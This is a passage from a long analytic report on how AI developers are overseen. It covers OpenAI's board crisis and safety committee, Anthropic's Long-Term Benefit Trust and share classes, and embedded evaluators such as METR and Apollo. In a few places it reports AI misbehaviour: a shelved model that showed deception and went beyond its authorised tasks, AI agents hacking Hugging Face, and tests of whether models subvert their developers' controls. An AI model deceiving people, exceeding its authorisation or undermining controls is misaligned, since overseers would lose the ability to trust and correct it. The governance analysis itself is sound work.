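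The directors kept their legal power throughout. No court blocked the dismissal, and nobody outside the board could remove them. They had stronger protection from removal than a Federal Reserve governor, but they still left, because the company depended on people the board did not control. The employees could resign together, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by doing so. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion would probably have collapsed without Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company's work elsewhere.

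Personal reputation worked against the overseers as well. Altman was the best-known person in the industry, and most of the staff had chosen to work for him. Few knew the outside directors. In 2024 Toner gave some of the reasons the board had left out, including that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had published such examples on the first day, employees might still have sided with Altman, but they would have had some evidence to weigh against their loyalty.

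The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of its findings, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders still cannot judge whether the directors were right. But the episode shows that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff and the main supplier support the chief executive.

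### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first, so he helped to oversee himself, but he left that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's managers brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Delaying one model is a smaller step than dismissing the chief executive, and employees are unlikely to resign over it.

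The board had granted these powers and could have withdrawn them, but that became harder when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint and dismiss the corporation's directors. Attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. It made several commitments to them.

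| What OpenAI undertook | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The committee remains part of the Foundation's board | The company's managers taking over the committee |
| The committee can demand safety measures or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Managers treating a pass on their own tests as permission |
| The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings | The chair answering for the company's profits, or missing what its directors discuss |
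| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Directors trading safety against returns to shareholders |
| The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in governance | OpenAI quietly removing these safeguards |

The last undertaking matters most for durability, because it involves an official whom OpenAI does not appoint. Axon could abandon its promise about face recognition without asking anyone, but if OpenAI abolished the committee, two attorneys general could sue. Whether they would depends on who holds those elected offices and how closely they are watching.

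The undertakings protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. The Foundation's board chooses who sits on the committee, and at the time of the restructuring, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board, but two is still a small minority. A board that found Kolter too strict could perhaps replace him with someone more accommodating without changing the committee's formal powers, much as governments try to regain control of independent central banks through appointments.

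The Foundation also benefits financially when the company does well, since its grant money comes largely from its stake. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a personal shareholding, because the directors don't keep the money.

In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He confirmed that it could ask for delays but declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the committee objects, if at all, unless the company explains its delays.

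### Christiano's appointment and the model OpenAI shelved

On 9 September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He had been a founding trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and then head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute. His technical knowledge is valuable because the committee depends on what managers tell it, and he is more likely than a general or a lawyer to notice which test is missing from a briefing.

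His appointment also lent OpenAI the reputation of a well-known critic of the industry's risks. Christiano seems to have anticipated this. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he described as rough expressions of his own belief. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that the rest of the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

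This is unusual advice from someone appointed partly for his reputation, but it is sound because outsiders cannot watch him work. Confidentiality may prevent them from learning that he persuaded the committee to demand another month of tests, or that the other members outvoted him. His statement does make a later resignation easier to interpret. It records what worried him when he joined, so readers could compare any reasons he gave for leaving with what he had hoped to achieve.

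Less than three weeks later, his standard had its first test. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

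Shelving a model in a competitive market is costly and easy for outsiders to verify, so it counts in OpenAI's favour. But it reveals little about the committee. The public explanation came from an executive, and it fits at least three accounts of who made the decision. Jain's team may have stopped the model before the committee had to consider it, the committee may have refused to approve it, or managers may have withdrawn it because they expected a refusal. In the last case, the committee would have influenced the decision without having to refuse. The timing is only weak evidence that Christiano played a role, because the tests that the model failed may have begun before he arrived.

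Predicting what OpenAI will do next depends on knowing who made the decision. If managers alone made it, getting the same result next year depends on Jain, her successor and whoever can overrule them, but if the committee made it, the undertakings to the attorneys general give some assurance that the committee will still have that power. Christiano's standard therefore works better for judging the developer than for judging the overseer. OpenAI could supply most of the missing information by publishing, for each major release, the date the committee considered the model and whether it approved, delayed or refused it. These details would not help a competitor or an attacker.

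### The share that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI, but its founders did not think this was enough. Anthropic explained in 2023 that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, because only shareholders can elect, dismiss or sue directors. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder with no interest in profit.

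Anthropic's charter provides for a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. The Trust once had 1,000 of these shares and has had one since September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public, this share has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters. But it lets the Trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised board. These directors oversee management together with the rest of the board.

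The Trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

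The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They advise the company, which must notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Their main power is to replace directors who make bad decisions. Replacing directors is slow compared with a launch, where the important choices may take a few days, and Anthropic's 2023 account describes the Trust as a body for long-range questions and extreme events. OpenAI's committee is better placed than the Trust to block a particular model, but less well placed to change who runs the board.

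Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In late October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for AI safety research, so both presumably depend on Anthropic's staff and on outside evaluators such as METR, some of whose employees now work inside the company.

### How trustees choose one another

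Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the boards of many hospitals do. Zinner reports that Anthropic's trustees choose by majority vote, that terms last one year, and that trustees can renew them without limit. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them. The short terms would be a serious weakness if the company made that decision. Morley and colleagues present them as a way to make trustees face regular evaluation by their peers. A trustee therefore has to keep the confidence of colleagues, who might be stricter or more lenient than she is. But when a trustee leaves, outsiders can't tell whether she wanted to stop or her colleagues wanted her to go.

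Anthropic keeps some influence over who becomes a trustee. Under the 2023 design, trustees had to consult its directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Under the final prospectus, they give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, adds that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. One of the company's top two executives therefore learns in advance who will join the body that elects most of her supervisors. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block an appointment, and candidates' strengths and conflicts are worth discussing with people who know the field. But a trustee who expects to work with the company for a long time may not want to begin by appointing someone its president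 dislikes.

The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) lists the seven board seats as of 7 October. Shareholders had elected three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left three directors elected by each side, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

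The Trust announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, so the directors it chose seem to have held a majority for only a few weeks before Kreps left. This probably did little harm, because directors seldom divide by who elected them. But if the board had split over a dangerous model that summer, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter in his own favour, even though the Trust had the right to a majority. A rule letting the remaining Class T directors share an empty seat's vote would solve this without rushing the search for a replacement.

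### The people who have served on the Trust

Nine people have been trustees since Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has been there throughout.

| Trustee | Known for | Time on the Trust | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Heading the research organisation RAND | 2023 | Left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 | The US AI institute, then OpenAI's board |
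| Kanika Bahl | Heading the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Heading the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Heading the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving, as chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Heading a national security think tank | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge on California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 | An executive post at Anthropic |
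| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

Five departures from five seats in a little over three years is about one per seat every three years. A central bank that changed governors this often would exceed the rate that Cukierman and colleagues treated as a warning sign. The comparison is loose, since the known reasons for these departures do not suggest that anyone forced the trustees out. Matheny and Christiano left because of other work. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, both praised the company's leadership.

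The turnover has still left the Trust short of members. Going by these dates, it has not had all five trustees since the end of 2023, and its membership fell to three in April 2024, January 2026 and August 2026. With three trustees, two votes make a majority, so two people could have chosen a new trustee or a director of one of the world's most valuable companies.

The Trust has also had no specialist in AI safety research since Christiano left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' skills may be adequate for choosing directors, which takes judgement about people, but are less adequate for recognising when a director has accepted a poor technical argument from management.

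Cuéllar's departure raises the most difficult question about the Trust's independence. Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. During those seven months the Trust appointed at least one director, Narasimhan. Cuéllar had no financial stake in Anthropic, so he met the Trust's main test of independence until he left. But the test doesn't cover what a trustee might later earn, a gap Piller also found among the Food and Drug Administration's advisers.

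There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. In January he was planning to return to Stanford University, which suggests that the job came up later. The precedent is the larger problem, because every future trustee now knows that Anthropic may hire from the Trust. A trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid choosing directors whom the founders would find difficult. The simplest remedy would be a rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave. The Trust would lose few good candidates, since most of its members have had careers that did not depend on AI companies. At a minimum, the Trust could announce when job talks began and whether the trustee had recused themselves from its decisions since then.

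Bernanke's appointment shows the appeal of personal reputation. In Anthropic's announcement, Shah praises the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" with which Bernanke led the Federal Reserve. Bernanke is famous and has little to gain from pleasing a technology company. But he earned his reputation for independence in an office with its own income, long terms and protection from dismissal. As a trustee, he has a one-year term and depends on the company for much of his information. His record is good evidence of how he behaves when the law protects him, but somewhat weaker evidence of how he would behave without that protection.

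### Who can overrule or change the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment in 2023 and allowed for changes to it, which could be used to correct a terrible mistake by the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to increase as the Trust's power grew.

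Outsiders could not check the details because Anthropic had not published the relevant agreements. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, asked the company to release the trust agreement and to commit to announcing any changes. It accepted that there should perhaps be limits on the Trust's power, so that investors or someone else could step in if the trustees failed, but argued that the public could hardly rely on the Trust without knowing who could do so and how.

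According to loops, the trust agreement and a voting agreement were both still unpublished on 7 October 2026. The Trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which might limit its choice of directors. The public charter allowed nobody to convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits to it, so some of the missing terms may have since become public.

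The registration statement changed what outsiders knew about the override. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders, who run Anthropic, and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a new class of stock with votes on only limited matters.

In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, employees had no formal vote on the board's decision, but more than nine in ten sided with the chief executive within days. If Anthropic's Trust replaced several directors to remove a popular chief executive, the founders and employees might not need to threaten to leave, because they could vote. However, Anthropic has attracted many people who worry about AI, and its employees might refuse to help the founders weaken a safeguard they had joined the company partly to support. An employee vote therefore makes it harder for the founders to make changes quietly, but it gives the Trust little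 protection once the staff have taken the founders' side.

Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in who can enforce its overseers' duties. Morley and colleagues name two parties that can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement: the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public's interest, the company might not want to sue them, and investors might be pleased. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can act even if every investor is content.

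### The founders' vote and what replaces it

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It now has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
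| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. A single Class F share gives the founders a majority of the votes on these matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary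 shareholders.

The founders cannot elect the Trust's four directors, and the Trust has no say in the other three. But the founders' share of the general vote affects how secure the Trust is. Outside investors can never win a general vote against united founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of it. If changing the Trust took 75% of the general vote, for example, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes, and investors could not reach the threshold without the founders.

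The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. According to KSL, companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have since abandoned it. Staggered terms did little to protect the vaccine committee, because the health secretary could dismiss all its members at once. They would protect Anthropic's directors only to the extent that the company's charter also restricts their removal.

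The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would become the strongest single force in the company after the founders left. This is close to what Weber called routinisation, in which authority moves from particular people to an office. Anthropic has planned for it unusually early, while all seven founders are still at the company. It has also considered the possibility that the Trust loses its share, in which case directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

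But the Trust might be less secure once the founders' Class F share is gone, because the whole general vote would pass to Class A shareholders. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, but these generally convert into voting shares when sold to unaffiliated buyers. If a large majority of shareholders can still change the Trust without its consent, investors could for the first time assemble that majority on their own. The trustees would therefore lose the founders' protection at the time when they held the most power. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting this override expire with the Class F share, or by requiring a long delay and a public explanation before anyone could use it.

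### Whether eminent trustees and founders are enough

Anthropic's defenders can make a reasonable case for both groups. Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs were well known before they joined and do not need the position, and a scandal at Anthropic would damage reputations they spent decades building. The founders' share protects the company from shareholders who might want faster releases. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* gave this as the purpose before the filing appeared, and Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing.

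Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows the danger from shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. Anthropic's directors would also be unlikely to lose their seats for refusing, because the founders' votes and the Trust's directors would support them.

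However, the founders are also investors. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth roughly $20 billion, and each founder would still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% that all seven have pledged. People with that much money may care little about another billion, and the pledge is evidence that they care about other things. But under the rules for federal officials or the Trust's own members, a shareholding this large would be a disqualifying conflict of interest. The founders' share gives them control, so the arrangement relies on them to put the mission ahead of their large financial interest.

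Voting power also does not prevent pressure through contracts. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Zinner notes that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company. But delaying a model delays revenue, so Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in 2023, when Microsoft had a lot of influence despite having no vote.

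Outsiders see very little of what trustees do, which weakens the claim about trustees' reputations in a different way. The public knows whom the Trust appointed and roughly when, but not which candidates the trustees rejected, what advice they gave or whether the company followed it. If Anthropic released a model that did great harm, Bernanke could truthfully say that trustees do not decide on releases. The scientist in the hypothetical case risked her reputation on a specific published report, whereas the trustees publish nothing comparable. A short yearly report on their advice and the company's response would put their reputations at much greater risk, and so make those reputations a better safeguard.

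Critics have a more basic objection, which is that a safeguard insiders can amend ultimately depends on those insiders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited OpenAI as a warning against assuming that real power in an AI company matches the power set out in its formal documents. Anthropic's stock market listing has not removed this doubt. At the listing ceremony, Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety was "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). His statement describes the company's people and culture, and the Trust exists partly in case those change.

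The objection is correct about one kind of dispute but too strong about others. The Trust should help against outside investors, who cannot now outvote the founders. It should also help if only one or two founders wanted to abandon the mission, since they could not change the Trust alone. It makes any retreat more visible too, because a listed company must promptly disclose amendments to its charter. The Trust is weakest when the founders and most of the staff agree and the trustees do not. That could easily happen over a powerful new model, when everyone at the company has worked on it for months and believes that a rival will soon release something worse.

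A waiting period would help in that case. Anthropic could require any vote to overrule or amend the Trust to wait six months before taking effect, and let the trustees publish their objections in the meantime. OpenAI's employees made up their minds over a weekend, before the directors had given them any evidence. With six months, the trustees could explain their reasons, and employees could hear them before deciding whether they still agreed with the founders.

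## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learn about new models mainly from the managers they oversee. Embedded evaluators could give these overseers and the public a second source of information. The idea gained support quickly in September 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

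### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. It supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

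Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

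OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work.

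All four agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

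Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it can also keep out an employee's warning if no document supports it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI with the position of an examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

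| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC examiner at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person it sends | The agency |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | The agency, from compulsory fees on banks |
| What they may see | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | All the bank's affairs |
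| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions and delays, and bars results on internal-only models | Not the bank, but the agency keeps the report confidential |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | It ends after six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any further access | The agency |

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious restriction, because AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and will publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined.

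Narrow terms have the advantage of showing readers exactly what the assessor examined. A six-week study of one set of tests may be more informative than a general impression from six months of open-ended observation at the company. But OpenAI sets the scope, and the report will not cover problems outside it.

### How far the evaluators resemble bank examiners

Amodei's September essay cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced METR's access. The comparison fits the working arrangements well. Like a resident bank examiner, METR's team works alongside the people it assesses and can follow a problem for months instead of relying on one annual visit.

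US law gives an OCC examiner the power to examine all of a bank's affairs, and a bank cannot send the examiner away because it dislikes a finding. The agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR, by contrast, has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and if Anthropic ignores a finding, METR can only say so in public. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

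Bank examiners also work under stricter rules about their next job. A senior examiner who has supervised a bank cannot take a paid job there for a year after leaving the agency. No similar law applies to METR's staff.

Statutory power does not guarantee good oversight, however. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Depositors did not know about these warnings because examiners' reports are confidential.

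METR is better than a bank examiner in this respect because it publishes its reports, but publishing is almost its only power. An examiner's report can be useful even if it stays secret, because the agency that receives it can act on it. A METR report gets its force from the reactions of insurers, customers and lawmakers, so redacting it withholds evidence from the people it depends on. A law could make METR's position more like an examiner's by requiring developers to grant access and by sending the full report to an agency that can act on it, which Illinois's audit law does not explicitly do.

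### Minimum conditions for embedding evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September, six days after Altman's promise. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions of AI catastrophe. Besides the conditions on ownership, other business and retaliation, the Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. It says evaluators should be able to speak to the board without going through managers, and should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. It also says the redaction process should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public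 safety.

METR's terms at Anthropic nearly meet the condition on access. They fall short on redaction, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, whether or not it falls under one of the letter's five headings. Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with the condition on other business. Part of its business is helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they have confidence in models such as Claude. It also announced a joint investment with Anthropic on the day the letter appeared.

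Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that did not meet several of the letter's conditions. Apollo had warned on 30 September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions. Neither organisation hid the gap between its public position and its agreement. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

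Still, these decisions show that the companies had the stronger bargaining position. An evaluator that refuses a company's terms gets no access, and the company can invite another. The Forum's twelve members would have more leverage if they agreed to reject any contract below a published minimum. Companies might then turn to consultancies, but few consultancies can match the skills of METR, Apollo and Transluce, and their absence would be noticeable.

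### The dispute over METR's ties

METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Donors have made this easier by committing about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR does accept free use of the companies' models for research. Gyges objects that this usage is the companies' main product and is worth millions of dollars. The objection exaggerates METR's financial dependence, because METR cannot spend the usage on salaries. But METR needs the models to do its job, so a company could still hurt it by cutting off access.

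In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It also disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside if its staff had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

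A more specific dispute concerns the Hugging Face incident, which METR helped to investigate. METR published its findings on 26 August. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This reply addresses the formal conflict, but not when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the appointment. No evidence has emerged that the appointment affected the findings. The marriage matters more for future work, because METR now has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models. A federal official whose spouse sat on a company's board would normally stand aside from investigating that company, and METR should follow the same rule.

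Critics have also examined METR's funding. Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, supported the research centre from which METR grew. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but notes that it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this is unproven.

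Bak-Coleman argues that, across the field, wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. He cites Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that checked those companies' environmental records. He says he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions.

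These ties differ in how directly they could affect a report. Someone discussing a job with a company can gain from pleasing it, but METR can solve that by taking the person off the assessment. A donor two steps away, who may never read the report, has much less influence over any one finding, though donors can still shape which questions the field studies. Dattani's two roles matter mainly because METR and Transluce now both assess OpenAI. If the two reach the same conclusion, their agreement counts for somewhat less than two independent opinions would.

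Friendships are harder to deal with. If they affect much of the organisation, recusal would leave too few people to do the work. People also may not notice how their friendships affect their judgement. METR could move out of the shared building and ask a reviewer with no friends at Anthropic to read each draft. Gyges suggests that METR also hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. An outsider, rather than METR's own staff, would then apply METR's reasonable-outsider test.

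Some White House officials regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Curi reports that critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. Friendships at Anthropic might make an evaluator lenient, whereas a strong belief that AI could destroy humanity might make her too strict. Under the climate panel's distinction, the friendships are a conflict of interest and the belief is a possible bias.

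An unnamed White House official also told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. This position is odd for an administration that thinks evaluators are too close to the companies, because it would leave the companies to check themselves. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, said the companies' voluntary steps were good but depended on their goodwill.

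### What METR has written about Anthropic

If METR's ties had made it timid, that should be visible in its reports. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic then planned to revise the report, and METR published an updated review that accounted for the planned changes.

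In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

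| METR's document | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to it | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it, but it did neither | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
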